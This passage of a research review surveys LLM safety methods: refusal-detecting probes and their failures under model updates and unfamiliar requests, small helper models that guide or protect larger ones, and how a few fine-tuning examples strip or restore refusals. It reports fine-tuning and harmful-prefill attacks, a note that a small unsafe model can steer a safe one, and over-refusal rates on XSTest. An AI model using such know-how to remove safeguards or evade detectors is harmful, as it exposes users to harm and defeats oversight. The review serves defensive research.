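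Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, makes a similar distinction in a study of political censorship. He calls the link between recognizing a topic and responding to it "routing". Probes could tell politically sensitive questions from matched controls in all the open-weight models he tested, but the models responded very differently, so recognizing a topic evidently does not determine the response. Human reviewers found propaganda in 94% of Qwen2.5-7B's replies to sensitive questions in Chinese, but judged 88% of GLM-4-9B's replies accurate. GLM-Z1 answered all the questions in English but refused 18.8% of them in Chinese.

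Frank's clearest example is Yi-1.5-9B, which recognized the sensitive questions but never refused them in English, but he left it out of his main results because of problems with the data. His intervention results are also weaker than he suggests in his summary. He reports that removing the political direction led to accurate answers in three of four models, but across those three the number of accurate answers rose only from 15 to 17 out of 32. The fourth, Qwen3-8B, began to invent facts and replaced Tiananmen with Pearl Harbor. The study supports the distinction between detection and response, but it did not test detectors of harmful requests.

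A detector can keep working after a model stops refusing harmful requests and still need adjustment when the model is updated. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes to flag 1% of harmless requests and then replaced the underlying models with later versions. In the worst case, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in their main tests, so a developer who checked only AUROC would have missed the increase in false alarms.

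The two results are compatible because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose the scores of harmless requests follow a bell curve and the threshold flags the top 1% of them. If an update raises the score of every request, harmful or harmless, by one standard deviation, the order stays the same but the probe now flags 9.2% of harmless requests. Tsatsos also found that the order stays mostly the same after large changes. When he moved probes from base models to chat and reasoning models built on them, the direction separating harmful from safe requests had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC on XSTest changed by at most 0.027.

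A provider can easily restore the false-alarm rate by running a stored set of harmless requests through the new model and moving the threshold until the probe flags 1% of them again. This worked in all nine cases of Shire and Kim's first set of tests. But the stored set needs protection. When high-scoring harmful requests made up 1% of it, the new threshold rose so far that the probe caught at most 1.7% of harmful requests.

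### Requests unlike the training examples

Unfamiliar requests are a more serious problem, because the probe may have learned the wrong signal. A probe has thousands of weights and often only a few hundred training examples, so it can fit almost any pattern. Frank showed this by shuffling the labels on 48 prompts. The probe still classified its training examples perfectly, but did no better than chance on new prompts.

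A probe's score on new examples can be misleading if they come from the same datasets as its training examples. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes that were more than 98% accurate on held-out requests from the training datasets. On two other sets of harmful requests, the same probes caught between 0% and 43%. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the original datasets, which suggests that the probes had learned much the same cues.

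To find out what those cues were, Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful content of requests with something innocent, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged most of these requests, so their accuracy fell to 8–37%. When the researchers reworded the innocent requests, accuracy recovered to 83–100%. The probes had largely learned the style in which people write test requests. The probes also flagged 40–80% of XSTest's safe requests.

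*Latent Undertow* (2026) found that even typing errors disturb probes that read a single token position. The effect is strongest at the misspelled word and fades over the following tokens, so reading the activations a little later recovered 95% of the lost accuracy.

A high score on XSTest doesn't guarantee success on other difficult requests. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tested probes on pairs of requests about the same topic, one harmful and one legitimate, such as deploying malicious software and analysing it after an attack. Language models drafted the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed each one by hand. Probes from five models had an AUROC of at least 0.996 on a broad test that included XSTest's safe requests, but only 0.701 to 0.860 on 70 matched pairs. At their original thresholds, the probes caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests in these pairs but also blocked 69% to 99%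 of the legitimate ones, even though they blocked few of XSTest's safe requests.

The harmful request in a pair scored higher in 83% to 93% of cases. But a legitimate request about one dangerous topic could score higher than a harmful request about another, so no single threshold worked well. When Schwarz chose new thresholds using some of the pairs and tested them on the rest, the average of the two error rates was still 23% to 33%. The single neuron may have the same problem, since Kazemi and colleagues measured its accuracy as a detector only on XSTest.

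Despite these failures, the activations may still contain the necessary information. Schwarz trained new probes on matched pairs from three of the models, and those probes could tell the two kinds of request apart. Kramár and colleagues likewise found that broad performance required varied training data as well as a better probe. How well a detector handles new kinds of request therefore depends mainly on the examples used to train it, and can't be predicted well from its resistance to changes in the model.

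Some decisions also depend on facts outside the conversation. An authorised security team and a criminal can send identical requests to analyse malicious software. Neither a probe nor a larger classifier can tell them apart from the text alone, so a provider that wants to serve the security team also needs a way to verify who is asking.

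## A second model that guides a larger one

In guided decoding, a second model influences which tokens the first one writes, without changing the first model's weights. One form swaps tokens between a base model and its trained version, but those models were the same size in the main experiments. If the second model can be much smaller, a developer could align one small model and use it to guide several large ones. How much this saves depends on the second model's size, how often it intervenes and how much computation each intervention takes.

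### Copying the effect of training from a small model

Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, introduced the forerunner of the newer methods. Proxy tuning takes a small model before and after alignment training and applies the difference to a large base model. A model gives every token a score, called a logit, before it converts the scores to probabilities. For each token, the program calculates

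large base model's logit + small aligned model's logit − small base model's logit

and then makes the conversion. If alignment training made a token ten times as probable in the small model, this multiplies the token's probability in the large model by ten, before the program rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1.

Proxy tuning used two 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2 to guide the 70-billion-parameter base model, and closed 88% of the gap to Meta's own aligned version, averaged over five measures. It closed more of the gap in behaviour than in ability. The share of toxic replies to hateful prompts fell from 67.4% to zero, the same as in the aligned version. Accuracy on school mathematics rose from 9.6% to 32.0%, which is about half of the way to the aligned version's 51.8%.

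The program has to run three models for every token, and all three need the same vocabulary. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes the need for a shared vocabulary by combining the models' predictions byte by byte. This let a pair of OLMo 2 models with 1 billion parameters guide Llama-3.1-8B, which then did better than either the Llama base model or the small aligned model alone.

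### Nudging a model when it is unsure

*NUDGING* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) replaced the arithmetic with a simpler rule in which the small aligned model writes a word only where the large base model is uncertain. As in the token-swapping experiments, the base and aligned models disagreed mostly at such positions. In one comparison, the base model gave its top token a probability below 0.5 at only 11% of positions, but these included more than 80% of the strong disagreements. Where the models strongly disagreed, a small aligned model could often replace the large one. The large aligned model's top token was among the small one's top three in 58% to 88% of these cases for Llama-2 and Gemma-2, though only 38% to 47% for OLMo.

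The base model writes for as long as its top token's probability stays at or above a threshold, which was 0.4 for Llama-2 and 0.3 for the other two families. When the probability falls below the threshold, the small model supplies one word and the base model resumes. Suppose that the threshold is 0.4 and the question is how many rolls a baker has left after making 12 and selling 5. With made-up probabilities, the reply could develop like this:

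| Reply so far | Base model's top token | Probability | Next to write | Text added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | Answer | 0.21 | Small model | Let's |
| Let's | see | 0.33 | Small model | start |
| Let's start | with | 0.72 | Base model | with the 12 rolls. |
| … the 12 rolls. | The | 0.28 | Small model | Then |
| … Then | subtract | 0.61 | Base model | subtract the 5 that were sold, which leaves 7. |
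| … which leaves 7. | Question | 0.35 | Small model | (ends the reply) |

The small model wrote three of the 16 words and ended the reply before the base model could invent another question. It also set up a step-by-step answer, but the base model did the subtraction.

In the experiments, the small model typically supplied about 10% of the tokens, and about 5% for Gemma-2. The table gives average scores on 11 tests of mathematics, reasoning and knowledge:

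| Family | Large base model | Small aligned model | Large base model with Nudging | Large aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (70B and 7B) | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma-2 (27B and 2B) | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo (7B and 1B) | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

Gemma-2's jump from 12.4 to 70.3 overstates what the combination adds, because the base model often fails to follow instructions at all. Anyone who can use Nudging already has the small aligned model, which scores 55.7 by itself, so the gain over that model is 14.6 points. With Nudging, Llama-2 beats its fully aligned version only because of a single test, which asks whether a coin is still heads up after several people each turn it over or leave it alone. The aligned model tended to answer that the chance was 50%. Without this test, the averages are 57.9 for Nudging and 58.6 for the aligned model.

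Still, the two models together can do tasks that neither does well alone. On the task of joining the last letters of several words, the large Gemma-2 base model succeeded 6.7% of the time and the small aligned model 4.7%, but the combination succeeded 86.0% of the time. Using a larger base model improved results much more than using a larger aligned model, which added little. GPT-4o also rated the nudged replies to harmful requests as much safer than the base model's. Nudging increased running time by about 15%.

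### When guidance makes replies worse

Later tests on newer models were less favourable. Gan, Li and Luo (2026), in *To Intervene or Not*, tried Nudging with nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Some pairs did better than the unguided base model and others did worse, and a Qwen model guiding a larger Qwen model failed on all six benchmarks. Pairs in which the helper supplied more than about 20% of the tokens generally performed worse.

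Gan and colleagues attribute this to helpers that are uncertain at the same positions as the base model. A bad suggestion takes the reply in an unfamiliar direction, the base model becomes uncertain again, and the program calls the helper again. Frequent intervention seems to be mainly a symptom, because capping it at 15% of tokens made the difficult pairs perform even worse. It is still a useful warning sign, because a developer can measure it on a few examples before running a full test.

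Their remedy, BlendIn, mixes the two models' probabilities instead of always accepting the helper's word:

P = α × P_helper + (1 − α) × P_base.

The helper's weight, α, is its top probability divided by the sum of both models' top probabilities, plus a small bonus if the base model also assigns the helper's choice a high probability. Suppose the base model gives a minus sign 0.30 and a plus sign 0.20, while the helper gives them 0.30 and 0.35. Nudging would insert the plus sign. In BlendIn, α is about 0.56, so the blended probabilities are 0.30 for the minus sign and 0.28 for the plus sign, and the program writes the minus sign. BlendIn improved performance on difficult pairs by up to 50%.

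### Reweighting tokens at uncertain positions

The helper in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does not write any tokens. It is a value model, which reads an unfinished reply and estimates how good the finished one will be. The method, called Sparse Inference-time Alignment, uses these estimates to adjust the base model's probabilities:

π(y | s) = π_base(y | s) × exp(β V(s, y)) / Z.

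Here s is the request and the reply so far, y is a possible next token, and V(s, y) is the value model's score for the text with y added. The constant β sets the strength, and Z rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. To save computation, the program scores only the base model's top candidates, of which there were ten in the experiments. With four candidates, made-up scores and β = 1, the calculation is:

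| Token | Base probability | Score V | Probability × exp(V) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| I | 0.3 | 2 | 2.22 | 0.68 |
| This | 0.2 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.17 |
| First | 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

The program makes this adjustment only where the base model is uncertain, as measured by the entropy

H = −Σ p ln p,

where the sum covers the probabilities p of all possible next tokens. A threshold of about 1.0 usually worked best. The entropy in the table is 1.28, so the program would intervene. If one token had a probability of 0.9 and two others had 0.05 each, the entropy would be 0.39 and the program would leave the choice to the base model.

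Hu and colleagues compared this entropy gate with choosing positions at random, at the start of the reply, or from the model's attention patterns. The entropy gate was the most reliable overall. When interventions were rare, acting at the start of the reply worked about as well for harmful requests, because the uncertain positions in those replies are mostly near the beginning.

Almost every model performed best when the program adjusted between 20% and 80% of tokens. Qwen3 base models needed only 20% to 40% to match or exceed their officially aligned versions on most tests, but Llama-3 base models remained less helpful and less truthful than theirs. GPT-4o graded replies to 100 harmful requests from 1 to 10 for overall quality, including harmlessness:

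| Model | Base | Adjusted at uncertain tokens | Adjusted at every token | Officially aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.27 | 8.17 | 8.11 | 5.61 |
| Qwen3-4B | 6.63 | 9.34 | 9.56 | 8.84 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.53 | 5.33 | 5.49 | 9.04 |

Hu and colleagues report that the Llama-3 base models caught up on safety, but these grades do not support that for the 3-billion-parameter model.

The families differ mainly in what their base models can already do. A value model can only choose among tokens that the base model proposes, and the Llama-3 base models often repeated themselves or copied the request. Qwen3's base models already wrote orderly answers. When a user asked for help breaking into a company's database, the 4-billion-parameter model even refused, calling itself "an AI language model programmed by OpenAI". Its training text had evidently included chatbot replies, so the guidance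 could draw on an existing tendency to refuse. The type of request also matters, because base models' predictions are less certain when they answer harmful requests, so more tokens pass the same entropy threshold.

In the main experiments, the value model was as large as the model it guided, which roughly doubled memory use even though interventions were few. The value model scores ten candidates at each intervention, so adjusting 20% of tokens takes an average of two value-model evaluations per token. In additional tests, a smaller value model with 4 billion parameters successfully guided Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion, and one with 3 billion guided Llama-3.1-8B. Training a value model took a few hours on one processor, but it required about 117,000 replies scored by another large model.

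### Intervening on danger instead of uncertainty

A base model can also be confident about a harmful token, especially once it has begun a harmful reply, and an entropy gate would miss this. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates, for each candidate token, the probability V that the finished reply will be safe. It removes every token with V below a threshold c and rescales the rest without changing their relative probabilities. Exponential reweighting, by contrast, can magnify errors in V. With β = 4, an error of 0.5 multiplies a token's weight by about 7.4.

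The filter also comes with a limit on unnecessary interventions. If p is the probability that the base model answers a given request safely, the share of safe replies that the filter would disturb is at most

c/(1 − c) × the average of (1 − p)/p,

where the average covers the requests that produced those safe replies. Suppose that p is 0.95 for every request. The limit is then 5.3% with c = 0.5 and 21% with c = 0.8. It assumes that V is exact, which no trained classifier achieves, so Einbinder and colleagues also describe how to set c using a separate collection of safe replies.

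### A very small helper that intervenes often

In *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) used a helper with 4 million parameters to guide models with 3 to 8 billion. The helper accepts or rejects each token that the large model proposes. An earlier method, MARA, used the helper at every step, but the helper's judgements were often close to 50/50.

Their method, TUSA, measures the helper's confidence as ln 2 − H, where H is the entropy of its two options. This is 0.005 when the helper gives acceptance a probability of 55%, and 0.49 when it gives 95%. TUSA multiplies the confidence by a measure of how rare the proposed word is, so common words such as "the" get low scores. It uses the helper only when the score is high compared with those of recent tokens, which skipped about half the interventions.

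Zhu and colleagues report that consulting the helper less often improved both safety and helpfulness, but their detailed results are mixed. Compared with consulting the helper at every step, TUSA made replies more helpful in 14 of 15 comparisons on safety benchmarks and less harmless in 9 of them. The overall preference score combines helpfulness and safety, so it can rise even when safety falls. The helper is tiny, but it still intervenes far more often than the one in Nudging, and reducing its interventions further might weaken the protection.

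### Small safety models that protect larger ones

Guidance can also strengthen a model that is already aligned. In *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025) used recovery training to teach TinyLlama, a chat model with 1.1 billion parameters, to refuse after a harmful opening. They then used TinyLlama to protect three larger chat models without retraining them.

TinyLlama drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once, which is faster than writing them one by one. The combined score for each token is

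P_large + α × (P_small − P_large).

The program also tracks how many drafted tokens it accepts. The two models tend to agree on harmless requests, but if the large model has started to comply with a harmful one, TinyLlama drafts a refusal and agreement falls. For the Llama-2 models, α is 0.3 while agreement is high and 0.8 when it is low. A refusal token with a probability of 0.05 in the large model and 0.9 in TinyLlama would score 0.31 when α is 0.3 and 0.73 when α is 0.8. When agreement is low, the program also considers tokens that only TinyLlama ranks highly.

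The table shows the results when replies began with 20 harmful tokens:

| Large model | Protection | Attack success rate | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | None | 34.2% | 15.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | Recovery training of the large model | 4.5% | 11.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | TinyLlama | 5.8% | 13.7 |
| Llama-2-13B | None | 32.4% | 32.3 |
| Llama-2-13B | TinyLlama | 5.5% | 26.5 |
| Vicuna-7B | None | 68.8% | 24.6 |
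| Vicuna-7B | Recovery training of the large model | 26.7% | 11.0 |
| Vicuna-7B | TinyLlama | 10.3% | 22.4 |

For Llama-2-7B, the small model protected almost as well as retraining the large one and did less damage to its mathematics. With TinyLlama, Llama-2-7B wrongly refused 20.8% of XSTest's safe requests, only slightly more than the 20.0% it refused without TinyLlama and well below the 29.6% after its own recovery training. Replies also took 8% to 29% less time per token. The 13-billion-parameter model lost the most in mathematics, which suggests that a weak helper may do more harm to a more capable model's performance.

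Shen, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron*, tried to reduce such losses by consulting the small model less. The "single neuron" is not part of either language model. It is a running total outside them, which the program updates at each token:

v ← (1 − 1/τ) × v + I,

where I measures the disagreement between the two models from 0 to 1 and τ controls how slowly earlier disagreement fades. The program intervenes when v reaches a threshold, then resets it. With τ = 2 and a threshold of 1, three disagreements of 0.6 in a row bring v to 0.6, 0.9 and 1.05, which triggers an intervention, whereas an isolated disagreement of 0.9 does not. Before the reply begins, the large model also rates the risk of the request, and this sets α to 0.9 or 0.1.

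With 20 harmful tokens at the start, this method cut the attack success rate from 67.3% to 3.9% for Vicuna and from 49.4% to 3.6% for Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen3-8B's rate was already only 2.7% and fell to 1.2%. Mathematics accuracy fell by 3.7 points for Vicuna and 2.7 for Llama, but did not fall for Qwen. The paper says that the method reduces unsafe replies without increasing false refusals, but its results contradict the claim about refusals. Llama's error rate on XSTest rose from 15.6% to 21.8%, and all three models did worse on another set of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

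Shen and colleagues also reran Wang and colleagues' method and found an attack success rate of 32.1% for Vicuna, about three times the 10.3% in the original paper. Both teams used 20 harmful tokens, a helper based on TinyLlama and the same judge, so the protection may depend heavily on implementation details.

In *Well Begun is Half Done* (Song, Wei and colleagues, 2025), an aligned model with 3 billion parameters writes only the start of the reply. A base model with 27 or 70 billion parameters takes over once it assigns the draft an average probability of at least 0.8 over six tokens. When a reward model compared the replies with reference answers, the harmlessness win rate of Llama-3.1-70B rose from 47.7% to 98.5%. Its scores in mathematics and programming did not fall.

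However, the small model may have written much more than the opening of each reply. It could draft up to 512 tokens, the maximum length of a whole reply in the harmlessness test. On a separate test of instruction following, results improved as the small model wrote a larger share of the reply. The experiment therefore shows that the combination works well, but it doesn't show that a short opening is enough to make a base model safe.

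A provider can use one small safety model to protect several larger models instead of retraining each of them, but it has to run the small model alongside each large one. Fei and colleagues warn that a harmful small model could reverse Nudging. Researchers have used a small unsafe model to steer a larger safe one, which requires access to the larger model's token probabilities.

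## A handful of training examples that remove or restore refusals

Guided decoding works only while the second model is running, whereas fine-tuning has a lasting effect. Very few training examples can determine whether a model refuses. *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 finding that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, weakened the refusals of one of OpenAI's GPT models. In 2026, Microsoft reported that training on one prompt weakened refusals in 15 open-weight models, though the training also relied on another model to grade the answers each model wrote.

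Restoring refusals can take as few examples as removing them. An aligned model that has stopped refusing seems to keep most of what refusing requires, so it needs little retraining.

### Repairing a model with one example

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned several aligned models on 100 harmful examples, then tried to restore each model's refusals by training it on a single example of a refusal. They had 256 candidates for that example, each a harmful request paired with a refusal written by the original Llama-2-7B-Chat. The requests came from 11 categories, such as fraud and malicious software, and none appeared in the safety tests.

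To choose among the candidates, they set up an optimization problem with two levels. At the lower level, the program fine-tunes the damaged model on a selection of candidates. At the upper level, it adjusts the selection to make this sum as small as possible:

KL(original ‖ repaired) on harmful requests + KL(damaged ‖ repaired) on ordinary tasks.

The first term is small if the repaired model responds to harmful requests as the original model did. The second is small if it still does ordinary tasks as the damaged model did, which matters because a customer may have fine-tuned the model to teach it a useful skill. If one candidate gives 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12 and another gives 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.35, the program selects the first. The second restores refusals more fully but does too much damage to the skill.

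The winning example was a general question about bypassing security checks, followed by a two-sentence refusal. The researchers trained each damaged model on it ten times. OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts no fewer than ten examples, so they used ten for GPT-4.1. A trained classifier judged the replies to 330 harmful requests:

| Model | Safe examples used | Attack success before damage | After damage | After repair |
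|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 0.0% | 95.2% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 0.0% | 96.4% | 0.0% |

The repair returned each model to roughly its original level of safety, or slightly above it. It did not make Mistral as safe as Llama, which suggests that the example reactivates a model's earlier safety training and adds little to it.

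The number of harmful examples made almost no difference to the repair. After fine-tuning on 1,000 harmful examples instead of 100, training on one safe example still reduced the attack success rate to 0.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, 17.0% for Mistral and 10.6% for Qwen. The repair also worked when the harmful data included the safe example's question with a harmful answer.

The choice of example mattered less than one might expect from the elaborate search. With Llama-2-7B, three general refusals each reduced the attack success rate to between 0.0% and 0.3%. Refusals about specific subjects did worse, but even the least effective, about malicious software, reduced the rate from 95.2% to 16.4%. In one effective example, which was hardly a refusal, a user asked to hear "something bad" and the model replied that it did not understand the question. Training on this exchange reduced the rate to zero for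 both Llama models and to 19.6% for Mistral.

Repairing Llama-2-7B took a little over a minute of processor time, which seems to cover the training but not the search. The models also kept their new skills. After Llama-3.1-8B learned to write database queries from a mixture of ordinary and harmful examples, its score on that task was 97.3% before the repair and 97.1% after. MMLU scores barely changed. Adding safe examples beyond the first hardly improved safety, and task scores began to fall.

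None of these tests measures over-refusal, although a model that has just practised the same refusal ten times might well refuse more harmless requests.

### Why one example can be enough

Training calculates a gradient, which lists how much a slight change to each weight would change the error on an example, and then moves the weights to reduce the error. Zhang and colleagues attribute the repair's success to the gradients from safe examples, which occupy only a few dimensions and point nearly opposite to the gradients from harmful examples.

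Two small vectors illustrate the second property. Suppose that a model has only two weights, one that controls refusal and one that stores a newly learned skill. Fine-tuning on a mixture of harmful examples and database queries changes them by h = (−4, 1), and training on a safe example changes them by s = (4, 0). The cosine similarity of the two changes is

(−4 × 4 + 1 × 0) / (√17 × 4) ≈ −0.97,

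which corresponds to an angle of about 166 degrees. Together the changes add up to (0, 1). The refusal weight is back where it started, and the skill is intact. An exactly opposite change, (4, −1), would have restored refusal but erased the skill.

A real model's weights form large matrices. To measure how many dimensions a gradient occupies, the researchers split the gradient for each matrix into a sum of simple patterns with strengths σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from strongest to weakest. The share of the gradient in the first k patterns is

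(σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …).

If the strengths are 10, 3 and 1, for instance, the first pattern accounts for 100/110, or 91%. In the four open-weight models, the first 20 patterns accounted for 86% to 95% of the safety gradient.

This concentration is partly automatic, because the gradient for a weight matrix is a sum of one simple pattern per token, so an example of 30 tokens cannot produce more than 30 patterns. Comparing examples is more informative. Zhang and colleagues found that the main patterns from one general refusal overlapped with those from the average of all the safe examples by 0.75 to 0.94, on a scale from 0 to 1. One refusal therefore changes the weights in much the same way as the whole collection would.

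Moving the weights along only the 20 strongest patterns also restored safety, although results in the paper's appendix suggest that it may take closer to 50. Even 20 patterns per matrix add up to more than 36 million numbers across Llama-2-7B. In a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, each pattern consists of two vectors of 4,096 numbers, so 20 patterns contain 163,840 numbers, and the model has 224 weight matrices of this size or larger. Moving the weights about 20% too far made the model refuse harmless requests.

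The evidence that the two kinds of gradient are nearly opposite is weaker. Zhang and colleagues do not report the angle between them. The successful repair is consistent with opposite gradients, but a safe example could also restore refusals through weights that the harmful training barely changed.

The paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, the number of training steps depends on r, roughly the number of dimensions that matter, and not on the model's size. In its experiments, Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters all recovered within ten passes. But the proof doesn't explain why recovery was so fast. It guarantees only that each step removes some minimum share of the remaining error, and that share is at most 1/r. If r were 20, the guaranteed reduction after ten steps would be at most about 40%, though the actual reduction could be larger. The proof also covers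 only the error on the training example, so it can't show why learning one refusal restores hundreds of others.

### Whether the repair lasts

Zhang and colleagues did not test whether further fine-tuning would damage a repaired model again, but two other experiments suggest that it could.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on 256 extra safety examples, which lowered its attack success rate from 6.2% to zero. Fine-tuning it on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers, then raised the rate to 85.7%, higher than the 75.4% for a model without the extra safety training. With 10,000 safety examples, the rate still reached 59.6%. A zero attack success rate immediately after safety training is therefore weak evidence that the model will stay safe.

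*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports a similar weakness in four versions of Llama 3 8B that researchers had newly trained to be safe. They fine-tuned each version on 400 harmless conversations, then scored its replies to 40 harmful requests from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). All four lost their safety. One version's score rose from 0.09 to 0.83, and another's rose from 0.08 to 0.91. Meta's own aligned version stayed at 0.12 after the same fine-tuning, so how developers train a model to be safe affects how well that safety survives.

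A repaired model differs from both, since it has its original safety training as well as the new example. Until someone tests a repaired model directly, a provider would be wise to repeat the repair after every fine-tuning job. This would add about a minute per job, but it protects only models the provider controls.

### Damage from harmless fine-tuning

The extra safety training in Guo and colleagues' experiment was not what made the model fragile. Ordinary aligned models also lost their refusals after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, provided that the training could change all the weights. Training a LoRA adapter did much less damage:

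| Model and training method | Attack success before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples | MMLU before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, all weights | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 68.6% | 55.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, adapter | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.6% | 68.2% | 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, all weights | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 74.3% | 69.7% | 50.6% |
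| Qwen2.5-7B, adapter | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% | 74.3% | 74.2% | 71.7% |

Guo and colleagues describe the loss of utility as mild compared with the loss of safety. That is fair for Qwen after 100 examples, but Llama lost more than 13 percentage points on MMLU. After 5,000 examples, Llama scored 28.0% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. A developer who checked the model's general abilities would have noticed a problem. The adapter results are more worrying in practice because 5,000 examples raised Llama's attack success rate to 44.8% but lowered its MMLU score by only about three points.

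Zhang and colleagues also measured harmless damage, using the narrower tasks that customers often want a model to learn:

| Model | Before | After school mathematics | After database queries | After dialogue summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 7.6% | 18.5% | 30.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 29.4% | 34.5% | 45.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 14.5% | 27.0% | 33.9% |

The one-example repair lowered all nine rates to their original levels or below. It also did better than a constrained loss that protects the opening tokens during training. In a test with Llama-2-7B and database queries, the attack success rate was 3.3% with the constrained loss and zero after the repair.

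Mathematics did the least damage to every model, but it is not always safe. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that training adapters on school mathematics substantially weakened refusals in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, though less than training on harmful data did.

Training settings may account for some of this variation. In *DataRx*, a study of seven tasks, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) raised the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, tenfold. This usually improved performance on the task and greatly increased the loss of safety. A customer who tunes the settings only for task performance would therefore tend to choose the more damaging ones.

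Chance also affects how often a fine-tuned model fulfils harmful requests. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, repeated each fine-tuning run five times, changing only the random seed, which determines things like the order of the examples. In the most extreme case, one copy of a small Llama model fulfilled 73% of harmful requests and another fulfilled 82%. A difference of a few points between defences, each tested in a single run, may therefore be due to chance. Microsoft recommends that teams test safety as well as capability whenever they adapt a model, and Fraser and colleagues' results suggest that they should test more than once.

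### What the damaged model still knows

Harmless fine-tuning seems to leave a model's ability to recognize harmful requests largely intact. Guo and colleagues brought the attack success rate back to zero with only ten safety examples after training on 100 harmless examples, and with 50 after training on 5,000. They also recovered some refusals without further training, by starting the reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". This reduced the attack success rate from 85.7% to 34.9% for the Llama model with 256 extra safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% for the one with 10,000.

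To see what had changed inside the model, the researchers converted the activations after each layer into token probabilities, as though that layer were the last. In the undamaged model, refusal words became more probable than compliance words in the late layers. In the damaged model, the probability of refusal words still rose, but that of compliance words rose earlier and went higher.

Guo and colleagues conclude that the damage lies mainly in the last layers, which turn the recognition of harm into a refusal. Two of their other results support this only weakly. In one, they copied the final layer's activations from the undamaged model into the damaged one and recovered 96.9% of the original preference for refusal. But the only step after the final layer is converting its activations to probabilities, so the copy was almost certain to reproduce the original model's first word, wherever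 the damage was.

After training on 100 harmless examples, the probability of a refusal became 11.2 times as sensitive to small changes in the weights in part of the last layer, while the same measure for science questions rose by a factor of only 1.2. However, the measure uses gradients from example refusals, and these gradients grow whenever refusals become less probable, so the increase may be partly a symptom of the damage to refusals rather than its cause.

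In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) calculated one direction for the harmfulness of a request and another for compliance, then compared a Llama model's activations before and after harmless fine-tuning. Activations for harmful requests shifted strongly towards compliance but only slightly along the harmfulness direction, and harmful and harmless requests remained clearly separate. This agrees with the earlier finding that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests had little effect on its internal representation of harm. It also helps to explain why a probe can keep working after the refusals it was meant to support are gone.

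### Which harmless examples do the damage

Several earlier studies attributed the damage to a few unusual examples whose gradients conflict with the model's safety training. If those examples were the main cause, developers could remove them and train safely on the rest. To test this, Guo and colleagues ranked the Alpaca examples by conflict in two ways and trained Llama-3.1-8B on the 100 with the least conflict. The attack success rate was 52.7% with one ranking and 66.7% with the other, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples. Choosing examples with little conflict helped, but most of the damage remained.

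DataShield ranks harmless training examples by how far each would shift the model along a compliance direction, and removes the highest-ranked ones before training. This direction is the difference of means between compliant replies and refusals to the same harmful requests. The researchers use the layer where the direction best separates the two kinds of reply, measured by the share of the variation along it that is between the two kinds rather than within them.

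In tests with three models and two collections of general instructions, the examples with large shifts did significantly more damage than those with small ones. Open-ended questions were the most likely to cause harm, and the damaging examples tended to have longer answers. This fits the results for narrow tasks, where dialogue summaries did more damage than mathematics. However, Fraser and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which lists, bullet points and mathematical formats were the most harmful. The ranking probably depends on the model and on how its style differs from that of the examples.

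To test the effect of unfamiliar answers, Fraser and colleagues kept the questions from two instruction collections but replaced the original answers with the small Llama model's own. Training the model on its own answers did far less damage, and for one collection it made the model slightly safer after the first pass. The damage therefore comes mainly from learning to answer in a new way rather than from fine-tuning itself.

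Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Offset Learning* that harmless data can substantially weaken a model's safety if training on it turns refusals into answers. Screening for harmful content therefore cannot catch every damaging example. A provider would also have to consider how the model already responds to the examples in its customers' data.

### Which safety examples help

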